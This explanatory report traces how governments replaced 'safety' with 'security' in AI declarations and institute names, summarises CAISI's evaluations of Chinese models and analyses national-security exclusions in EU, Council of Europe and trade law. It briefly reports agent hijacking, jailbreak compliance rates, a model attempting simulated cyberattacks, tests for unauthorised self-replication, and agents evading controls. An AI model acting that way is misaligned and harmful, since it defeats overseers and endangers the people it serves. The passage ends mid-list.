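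Britain gave a different explanation for not signing the statement. A government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of it, but that it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, and later that week it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

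Critics were unconvinced. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, said the refusal risked damaging the credibility Britain had earned on safe and ethical AI. Others suspected that London was simply following Washington, which Downing Street denied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wanted more attention to dangerous AI, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity because governments were not moving as fast as the technology.

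The British government was right that the Paris statement says almost nothing about national-security threats such as attacks on power grids or help for bioterrorists. That is a reason to call the statement weak, but it isn't obviously a reason to refuse to sign it, since nothing in it would have prevented Britain from doing more. Britain's explanation is also harder to accept because a year later it endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that says even less about threats to national security. A wish to stay close to the Trump administration may well have played a part, but no public evidence settles whether it did.

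### "Secure" without "safe"

The texts that followed no longer paired the two words. In November 2025 the leaders of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, met in Gyeongju, South Korea, and adopted a five-year plan for AI. APEC (2025) calls for "secure, accessible and reliable AI ecosystems" and for "secure and resilient" infrastructure. The words "safe", "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it.

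"Secure" in this plan mostly describes things a business can depend on, like a data centre or a power supply. The leaders encouraged members to review their readiness for AI, exchange policies, train workers and attract investment, and repeatedly described these steps as voluntary. The plan doesn't mention catastrophic risks, which is unsurprising for an economic programme from an economic forum, though the leaders could easily have included the established formula and chose not to.

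India took the same approach at its AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the successor to the three earlier summits. The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has a section called "Secure and Trusted AI" but doesn't mention safety. The endorsing governments recognised the importance of "security in AI systems", of voluntary measures led by industry, and of better understanding the "potential security aspects". The declaration gives no examples of these aspects and doesn't mention weapons, criminals or runaway systems.

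The word "safe" was already missing from a draft that circulated among EU governments on 10 February. That draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), has the same section in the same words. It was a revised version, so somebody may have removed "safe" earlier, or the Indian hosts may never have included it.

Almost anyone could endorse the New Delhi Declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations as endorsers when the summit closed, and the ministry's list later reached 92. The list includes the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. The drafters dropped the words "safe", "inclusive" and "sustainable" and the reference to human rights, all of which had appeared in the Paris statement. They used the word "voluntary" ten times. Governments mostly "take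 note" of a series of platforms and guidelines, which in diplomatic language means only that they acknowledge the documents exist.

The word "safe" may be part of the reason the United States did not join the Paris declaration, given what Vance said there. But the Paris and India declarations differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which change led the United States to join the second. India also wanted a large attendance, and governments give up nothing by joining a declaration that requires so little of them.

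### Shenzhen, where AI itself disappeared

China hosted APEC in November 2026. On 16 November, the Egyptian news site El Balad reported that China had proposed a statement on the digital economy, AI and human well-being to senior officials. The proposal encouraged wider use of AI and addressed the risks of unsafe development.

The statement the leaders published four days later (APEC, 2026) is quite different. It is about "digital and emerging technologies" and employment. It mentions AI only in the name of the 2025 plan, as does the Chinese text published by Xinhua. The word "safety" appears only in the phrase "occupational safety and health".

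Some of the new wording looks like the old plan with "AI" replaced by "digital and emerging technologies". In Gyeongju, the leaders wanted to help workers through "the AI transition" and to take account of their "foundational AI knowledge". In Shenzhen, they wanted to help people through "the digital and emerging technologies transition" and to take account of their "foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge", an awkward phrase that was probably adapted from the earlier one.

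The summit's main document was hardly more detailed. Xinhua's *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026) records that it was adopted on 19 November, under a title that avoids the word "declaration". Observers had expected China to push for AI regulation, according to *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. On that subject, the leaders only commended APEC's efforts to advance discussion.

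The Shenzhen texts do mention some dangers. TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime* quotes a passage about data breaches, online scams and the "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes". The Russian agency presented this as a promise to fight crime committed with AI, which is a reasonable interpretation, though the quoted words don't mention AI. The passage covers harm caused by an attacker, and no comparable passage has come to light about other harm, such as from a system that escapes control, even though Xi raised that danger with Trump on the day the leaders adopted the Outlook.

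It is not publicly known who removed AI from the statement. APEC works by consensus, so any of the 21 members could have objected. ABC Color describes AI regulation as an important point of contention between China and the United States, and Trump rejected global regulation during the same visit, so an American objection is the most likely explanation. If so, the disagreement had shifted from the choice between "safety" and "security" to whether a joint text should address AI's risks at all.

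### What a word count can and can't show

The table shows the change through counts of words that begin with "safe" or "secur" in the English version of each text. The counts exclude titles, footnotes and lists of signatories but include headings within the text. They also exclude "cybersecurity" because it begins with "cyber". The lengths are approximate, and so are the two counts for the long American resolution.

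| Text | Length in words | "safe…" | "secur…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 1,135 | 15 | 1 |
| US-led UN resolution, March 2024 | 3,000 | about 30 | about 25 |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 680 | 13 | 2 |
| China-led UN resolution, July 2024 | 1,600 | 6 | 5 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 800 | 6 | 2 |
| APEC AI Initiative, November 2025 | 1,350 | 0 | 6 |
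| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 915 | 0 | 4 |

The texts differ in length, so rates are more comparable than raw counts. The Bletchley declaration has 15 "safe" words in 1,135, or about 13 per thousand. The rate is about 19 per thousand in the Seoul text and between 7 and 8 in the Paris text. At the Bletchley rate, the 915-word New Delhi declaration would contain about 12 such words and the APEC plan about 18. Neither contains any, and their length can't explain the absence.

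The count is much less useful for the UN resolutions. The American resolution has about 30 "safe" words and about 25 "secur" words, but more than 20 of each come from the repeated formula "safe, secure and trustworthy". Of the other "safe" words, seven are forms of "safeguard" and one is "safety", in a sentence about the safety of women and minorities online. In the Chinese resolution, all five "secur" words come from the formula, and one of those is in a citation of the American resolution's title.

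Counting words also groups together different meanings. The only "secur" word at Bletchley is about food, and one of APEC's six is about energy. Two of the six "safe" words at Paris are in a sentence thanking the hosts of earlier summits, so they refer more to the past than to the signatories' plans.

A text can also describe a danger without using either word. The Bletchley Declaration refers to "misuse" and "issues of control", which a search for "safe" would miss. Counting uses of "risk" helps a little. The word appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, including in "risk-based", and never in the New Delhi Declaration, which suggests that the later drafters dropped the subject as well as the vocabulary.

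The word counts don't measure how much a government has promised. The Seoul ministers' plan to define thresholds mattered more than a dozen mentions of safety in a preamble would, even though they failed to deliver the thresholds at Paris. The comparison also works only in English, since the Chinese word *anquan* would normally cover both "safety" and "security".

Word counts can mislead badly. The Shenzhen statement would score one for "safe" because it mentions occupational safety, and so would rank above the New Delhi Declaration, even though only the declaration is about AI.

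## Why did governments take "safety" out of their institutes' names?

While diplomats dropped "safe" from their joint texts, Britain and the United States took "safety" out of the names of the bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June and has since been renamed again. The new names alone are little evidence that the institutes' work changed, but readers can check this against the research they publish.

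### What Britain changed

Peter Kyle announced the British institute's new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign-policy leaders, three days after the Paris summit closed. Ten days later, he explained the change to Parliament in a letter to the committee chair. He argued that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that the new name was closer to what the public expected of the institute.

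Some practical changes came with the name. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists AI-generated images of child sexual abuse among the team's subjects. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, to assess AI models. That collaboration probably wasn't new, since Kyle's letter describes it in the present tense.

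Kyle also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He said his department dealt with such matters elsewhere, for instance through a programme that supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI.

The government presented all this as a change, but also as a continuation of the institute's existing work. Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and told Parliament in a written statement that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the same press release that the focus had been on security "from the start". He said this before critics had spoken, but it is the best short answer to them.

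Hogarth was mostly right. When the government founded the institute in 2023, it planned to test AI for dangerous uses, weak safeguards and loss of control. But it also listed harm to society as a priority, and bias fits most naturally there, so ministers did drop part of the original plan, at least on paper.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, objected to that. In *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Say quotes its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, who praised the work on crime but was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the AI Security Institute's remit. Birtwistle pointed out that the *International AI Safety Report* treats bias, discrimination and privacy as well-established harms. Kyle had cited the same report in his letter, but only for its warning about models that act without human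 direction. Full Fact made a similar complaint, calling the change "disappointing", according to UKTN (2025).

Kyle's answer, that other officials handle bias, is fairly convincing when a bank uses software to judge loan applications. It is less convincing for the largest general-purpose models, because the institute has the staff and company contacts to test them and a programme that supports fairness projects does not.

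AI Now, an American research institute critical of the AI industry, was worried about military use, and its statement doesn't mention bias (Khlaaf, 2025). Khlaaf saw the defence laboratory's involvement as a sign that Britain wanted to use advanced AI in its armed forces and intelligence services, where an adversary could exploit a model's weaknesses or extract the sensitive data it was trained on. She feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear such systems before they were ready, and wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships.

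That last point was a good one, because in the same press release the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, a company whose models the institute tests, to explore using its assistant Claude in public services. A government that hopes to buy a product has some reason to want it to pass the institute's tests. Nothing suggests that the institute has been lenient with Anthropic, but Khlaaf was asking for a structure that would give nobody reason to suspect it.

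Not all the critics wanted a broader remit. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti, of the Center for Data Innovation, complained that the institute would still concentrate on narrow risks. She would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" to help people use AI.

Some observers doubt that the official reasons were the real ones. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the refusal to sign in Paris and the new name as parts of a single turn away from safety and towards American priorities. The timing is consistent with this view, and so are the excluded subjects, since the Trump administration treats much work on bias and online speech as censorship. But Britain renamed its institute almost four months before the United States did, and Kyle promised to test models "wherever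 they come from", including American ones. A wish to please Washington probably influenced the institute's name more than its research.

### The American institute, renamed twice

Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, went further than Kyle. In June 2025 he complained that people had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

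The new center kept part of the old institute's work. It would make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks, biological threats or chemical weapons. Loss of control isn't among the examples. The statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" by AI systems, but only as something to look for in adversaries' products.

Other tasks were new and had little to do with preventing harm. Lutnick told the center to compare American AI with that of adversaries and to track how widely other countries' systems were spreading. He also told it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and to help secure American dominance of technical standards. Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" mostly in the sense of protecting people from misuse, and Lutnick added national security in the sense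 of staying ahead of other countries.

American commentators disagreed about how much the change mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission" under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from reducing long-term risks to speed and global competition. Both had a point, because the center kept the old tests but gained a second purpose that could conflict with them.

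The names kept changing. In May 2026 the institute's consortium of about 280 outside organisations also dropped "Safety" from its name (FedScoop, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*). A draft bill from June 2026 would set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", a name close to the British one (House Science Committee, 2026). By the autumn the administration had chosen a different name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which matches its new term for AI.

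### Testing a rival's models

CAISI's best-known work under its new name is a series of tests of Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 ordered it to publish such evaluations. The first covered DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had surprised American developers that January. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which CAISI is part of, summarises the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

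The testers compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

The more worrying results concerned attacks. In a simulated environment, the evaluators ran each model as an agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user, and gave it malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on leading American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. In another test, which combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of the requests,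 compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also measured how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. CAISI also counted downloads, which had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

Four later reports followed.

| Model (developer) | Published | Capability | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
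| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind the United States | Often cheaper than a comparable American model |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Similar to an American model of December 2025 | Resisted known hijacking attacks, but answered more sensitive biology questions than American models |
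| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Well behind the best American models in cyber tasks | Safeguards did not stop it attempting cyberattacks |

The figure of eight months comes from a method that educational testers use. Given a record of which students answered which questions correctly, item response theory estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI (2026) treats each model as a student. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is

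*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converts ability into points, and each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an American model with about the same ability as DeepSeek's and found GPT-5, which was eight months old.

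The testers took reasonable care to be fair. They chose the benchmarks before they saw the results, included two whose tasks are not public, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that they were running the model properly. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek V4 was the cheaper model on five of seven benchmarks, a result unfavorable to American industry. But the lag depends on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, its model looked about as good as American models that were only two months old.

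CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is similarly balanced. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none worked. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when testers asked it to build working exploits for known software flaws without giving a reason. CAISI cautions that anyone can download GLM-5.2's weights and strip out its refusals, so prompt-based tests show only the minimum of what a determined attacker could get from it.

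These reports use "security" in all its senses. Hijacking is an attack on the AI system, and a jailbreak helps someone misuse the system. The eight-month lag and the download counts measure the relative strength of two countries. Lutnick focused mainly on relative strength when he presented the DeepSeek results. He said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

Political content fits none of these senses well. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. China's national standard classifies a chatbot's departure from the official line as an *anquan* risk, while CAISI treats adherence to that line as a possible risk to American national security. A company in Beijing can't satisfy both, but it could fix its defences against hijacking, which would benefit everyone.

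British testers took part in the last report in the series, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had Kimi K3 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Because the network had no active defenders, the result means the model could attack small, badly protected businesses, but it doesn't mean the model could break into a bank.

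The two institutes published these results a week after the model's release and days before Moonshot AI planned to make the weights available to anyone. They reported on a danger that would concern any government, including China's, and left out politics, price and popularity.

### Did the work change with the name?

The renaming changed very little in Britain. In November 2024, three months earlier, the British and American institutes published a joint test of an Anthropic model that covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of safeguards. The British institute's later studies of novices and viruses, its work on universal jailbreaks and its test of Kimi K3 are part of the same programme.

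The institute also kept working on risks that don't involve an attacker. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission. That July it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million international fund for research into making AI systems do what people intend. These projects, like its November 2026 warning about human oversight, support Kyle's claim that the work would stay the same.

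The American record is more mixed. Before the change, the institute tested American models and published draft guidance to help developers, in NIST's words, "evaluate and mitigate risks". Afterwards, the model evaluations it published were mostly of Chinese systems, with American ones included for comparison. The institute still asked the same technical questions about biology, cyberattacks and safeguards, but Americans learned more from the results about DeepSeek than about the products most Americans use.

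Loss of control came back in autumn 2026 as a security issue. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for when AI agents act without instructions and get around the controls on them. Developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm it is contained before agents resume work, and notify the government. CAISSI wrote the document with the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, and the federal cybersecurity agency, and modelled it on how companies respond to hackers. An engineer would call this a safety problem, but the American government could evidently work on it once it looked like a security incident.

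Surprisingly, bias is still on the US government's agenda. When the consortium dropped "Safety" from its name, it got six working groups, including one on the bias and limitations of generative tools. The existence of that group shouldn't count for much, because FedScoop found no public record of what the consortium had achieved in its first two years.

A shortage of money and staff may limit the American center more than its name does. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). One director lasted days in April 2026 and the next a few months, and by November the center still had no permanent head. In August, Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The center did publish guidance for developers in October,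 but that guidance can't replace test results.

Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Some people hope this will bring the center more influence and money. Others fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy. If he is right, the word "security" has a practical effect here, because other governments and the public can't learn from tests that are kept secret.

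### The international network

Ten governments linked their testing bodies in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024), issued in San Francisco, refers to "AI safety" in almost every paragraph. The members planned to share research, agree on good ways to test models, run joint tests and help other countries take part.

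An early exercise led by Singapore, Japan and Britain checked how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may accept it in another. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists all ten members except the United States as participants.

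In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the network's name too. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the pace of AI development and the group's long-term priorities, but these reasons are too general to explain the choice of name. A likelier explanation is that the American member no longer called itself a safety institute and that "measurement" was acceptable to all the members.

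The neutral name kept the United States in the network. All ten members still belonged in July 2026, when the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper records. This work is useful but modest, because the members agreed on how to measure a model but not on what result should stop a company from releasing it.

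Canada, Singapore and Australia have kept "safety" in their institutes' English names. But even a safety institute has to keep secrets for security reasons. In a blog post on what evaluators should share, the Canadian institute argued for openness about test methods but wanted evaluators to withhold data on weapons and details of jailbreaks.

### China's counterpart

China has never belonged to the network. Its nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute appeared around the Paris summit in February 2025, the same month Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, and it presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the institutes, ready to speak with them on the country's behalf.

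The association links existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry, which continue their own research. Britain's institute, by contrast, is a single government laboratory. The association gives foreign institutes a point of contact they had lacked, but foreign officials can't assume it speaks for the Cyberspace Administration, which writes many of China's binding AI rules.

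Its Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally a "research network" for AI "development and *anquan*". The English name reverses the order and puts safety first. The founders probably chose that order to suit the foreign institutes they hoped to work with, two of which soon dropped "safety" from their names.

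## What legal difference does it make whether a measure is called safety or security?

In treaties, statutes and trade disputes, calling a measure "safety" or "security" can decide whether a rule applies at all. The choice matters much less in the name of a testing institute, which a government can change without changing anyone's legal duties. Europe's two binding texts on AI largely do not apply to national security. In trade law, a government can cite either safety or security to justify breaking its commitments, but a safety justification has to pass far stricter tests.

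### What the exclusion clauses cover

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that join this Framework Convention promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 requires them to apply the treaty to their own public authorities and to companies working for them (Council of Europe, 2024). They must also address the risks that other companies create, but can choose how.

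Article 3 treats national security and defence differently. A government "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though it may choose to. Those activities must still respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. Matters relating to defence "do not fall within the scope" of the Convention, so Article 3 places no such conditions on them.

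The Council of Europe (2024) tries to keep the national-security clause narrow in its explanatory report, which helps readers interpret the treaty but can't settle its meaning. If a system has both civilian and security uses, the Convention still covers the civilian ones. It also covers ordinary police work, including work against threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake. The drafters took the defence exclusion from the Council of Europe's much older founding statute, which excludes national defence from all the organisation's work.

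Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national-security clause a "blanket exemption". This overstates it a little, partly because the article misquotes the clause as covering "national interests", without the word "security", and almost anything a government does could serve a national interest. But the criticism is partly right even with the correct wording. The phrase "related to" requires only a loose connection, and Article 3 doesn't define national security, so each government will at first decide for itself what the term covers.

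The Convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The European Union, which is not a Council of Europe member, ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and no other ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China.

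The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this "expressive hard law", Portfolio reports. The treaty is binding in form, but governments can take credit for signing it long before they have to carry it out. Even so, under the general law of treaties, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is in force and applies directly to companies and public bodies. Its third paragraph on scope has three parts, which the compliance company Holistic AI reproduces, with the amendments of 2026, in *Article 2 Scope*:

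- The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body does the work for them.
- It does not apply to AI systems that companies sell or agencies use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".
- It does not apply to systems outside the EU market if people in the EU use the output only for those purposes.

The word "exclusively" makes this exclusion look narrower than the Convention's, because a company that sells one system to both hospitals and intelligence agencies can't claim that the whole product is exempt. However, recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, widens the exclusion for the buyer. In the text that the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, a civilian or police system falls outside the Act when someone uses it for military or national-security purposes, even without modifying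 it. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* mentions only systems "exclusively designed" for such purposes and leaves out those excluded because of how they are used.

The Convention will not fill the gap that the AI Act leaves. According to an EU document on EU Monitor, both exclude national security, and the Act is the main law through which the Union will carry out the Convention.

The AI Act's national-security exclusion might not survive a court challenge. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that governments escape EU law on national-security grounds only when they act without private companies. The AI Act exempts private contractors too. Vogiatzoglou (2024) argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that this conflicts with the court's interpretation of the EU treaties, which rank above the Act.

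### One model and four users

Suppose a company sells a model that analyses video. The model can find a face in a crowd and detect changes in how a person looks or moves. Four organisations in an EU country buy it.

A hospital uses an AI system to watch intensive-care patients and call a nurse when one has trouble breathing. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a "safety component" of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment. Medical devices of this kind usually need one. The company that makes the system must manage its risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. It must also protect the system against attackers, so a law about safety also requires what engineers call security.

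The label also matters in the hospital. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, limits safety components to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The provider determines that purpose. If the hospital used the same model only to shorten the queue for its car park, the purpose would be convenience, and the high-risk duties would probably not apply.

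The police use the model to search recorded footage for a robbery suspect. Law enforcement is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the maker has similar duties and the police have several of their own. According to the text at SpringLex, officers can't search the footage in an untargeted way, without a link to something like an offence, a real threat of one or a missing person. They can't base a decision that harms someone's legal position on the match alone, and they must document each use in the police file. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the Act also requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights. The Convention will also cover the police in countries that have ratified it.

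The intelligence service runs the same search on the same footage, but to find a foreign agent. The Act places none of these duties on the service, and the Convention would not require any, but human-rights law still applies. According to the Council of Europe, a national-security measure that interferes with human rights must have a basis in law and, where the relevant treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised it. Vogiatzoglou writes that EU data-protection law can still apply if a private company or the police first collected the data.

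The army uses the model to guard a base or, in wartime, to find targets. Neither the Act nor the Convention covers these uses. Soldiers must obey the laws of war, which require them to distinguish combatants from civilians, and most countries have accepted a duty to check that a new weapon is lawful. These obligations concern the use of force and do not include a general duty to document how an AI model was trained or how often it fails.

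For now, the four users differ less than they appear to, because the European Union has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Most of the Act's bans already apply, including one on most live facial recognition by police in public places, but the intelligence service is exempt from those as well.

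The boundary is hardest to draw in counter-terrorism, where police and intelligence services often pursue the same people. In its 2020 ruling, the Court of Justice described a threat to national security as more serious and specific than the general, permanent risk of crime and disorder. Vogiatzoglou doubts that a company could apply this distinction when it builds a system, because nobody yet knows what threats the buyer will face. She also reports that civil-society groups fear governments will extend the exclusion to cover border control.

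Commercial pressure may limit the damage. Vogiatzoglou argues that a company selling to both civilian buyers and intelligence services would have to build one version that complies with the Act and another that does not, and the second might not be profitable. If so, the intelligence service will probably buy a model built to the civilian standard. But nobody could use the Act to make the service record its searches or have a human check the matches.

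### "Responsible" military AI

Governments have dealt with military AI mostly through declarations, in which the main word is "responsible". The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including most NATO members but not China or Russia.

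The states that endorsed the declaration agreed to use military AI in line with international law, train the people who operate it, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. They also agreed to test systems throughout their life cycles and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The declaration has no inspectors and creates no legal duties. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the American drafters left that out of the revised text.

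The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported a call to action. A similar number endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China were not among them. That same month, both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which doesn't mention weapons.

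"Responsible" suits an army better than "safe". An army can hardly promise that a missile is harmless, since one that works as designed will kill people, but it can promise that someone will decide when to fire it and answer for the result. The word also follows earlier American usage, since the Pentagon listed "responsible" first among its five ethical principles for AI in 2020.

The military texts still mention safety. The Political Declaration calls on states to test the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of their systems, a phrase taken almost unchanged from the Pentagon's principles. Both words keep their engineering sense there, because an army wants to prevent accidents, such as a system firing on its own side, as well as hacking by an enemy.

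The UN General Assembly's two better-known AI resolutions concern only civilian uses. In December 2024 it adopted a separate resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. Civilian intelligence services seem to have no comparable declaration. They fall outside the AI Act, and the promises about "responsible" use mostly cover armed forces.

### Two exceptions in trade law

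In trade law, a government that restricts exports has to defend itself if another country complains. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, forbids most bans on exports and imports. It also requires each member to treat all other members alike. A member that bans chip sales to China but allows them to Japan breaks both rules, unless an exception applies. If the two sides can't settle a complaint, a panel, usually of three trade experts, hears the case.

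Article XX(b) is the GATT's closest equivalent to a safety exception. It allows measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Panels first ask whether the measure really has that aim. They then decide whether it is necessary by weighing the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it and how much the measure restricts trade. They also ask whether one that restricts trade less would work as well. A measure that passes these tests must still not discriminate arbitrarily between countries "where the same conditions prevail", or serve as a disguised restriction on trade.

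Governments can win under this article. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body, which used to hear appeals from panels, upheld a French ban on asbestos because asbestos causes cancer and controlling its use would not have protected workers well enough. Brazil lost a case in 2007 over its ban on imports of retreaded tyres. It had imposed the ban because old tyres pile up, catch fire and collect water in which disease-carrying mosquitoes breed. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary for health, but ruled against Brazil because it had exempted its partners in the South American trade bloc Mercosur, whose tyres pose the same risks.

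The security exception, Article XXI, is worded very differently. Paragraph (b) allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action:

- relates to nuclear materials;
- relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment; or
- takes place in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

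Another paragraph of Article XXI covers action that a member takes to meet its obligations under the UN Charter. The article does not require a government to consider milder alternatives. A government that invokes it may also discriminate between countries as much as it likes, since no one expects a country to sell weapons to its enemies on the same terms as to its allies.

### How a panel tested the security exception

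For about 70 years, governments disagreed over how much the words "which it considers" leave to the government that invokes the exception. A WTO panel first ruled on the question in April 2019, in a case called Russia – Traffic in Transit. Russia had restricted road and rail shipments of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. When Ukraine complained, Russia invoked the security exception and told the panel that it had no power to look further. The panel disagreed and worked through these steps:

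1. It asked who decides whether the exception applies. The panel concluded that a government may judge what is necessary, but not whether one of the listed situations exists. Otherwise there would have been little point in listing them.
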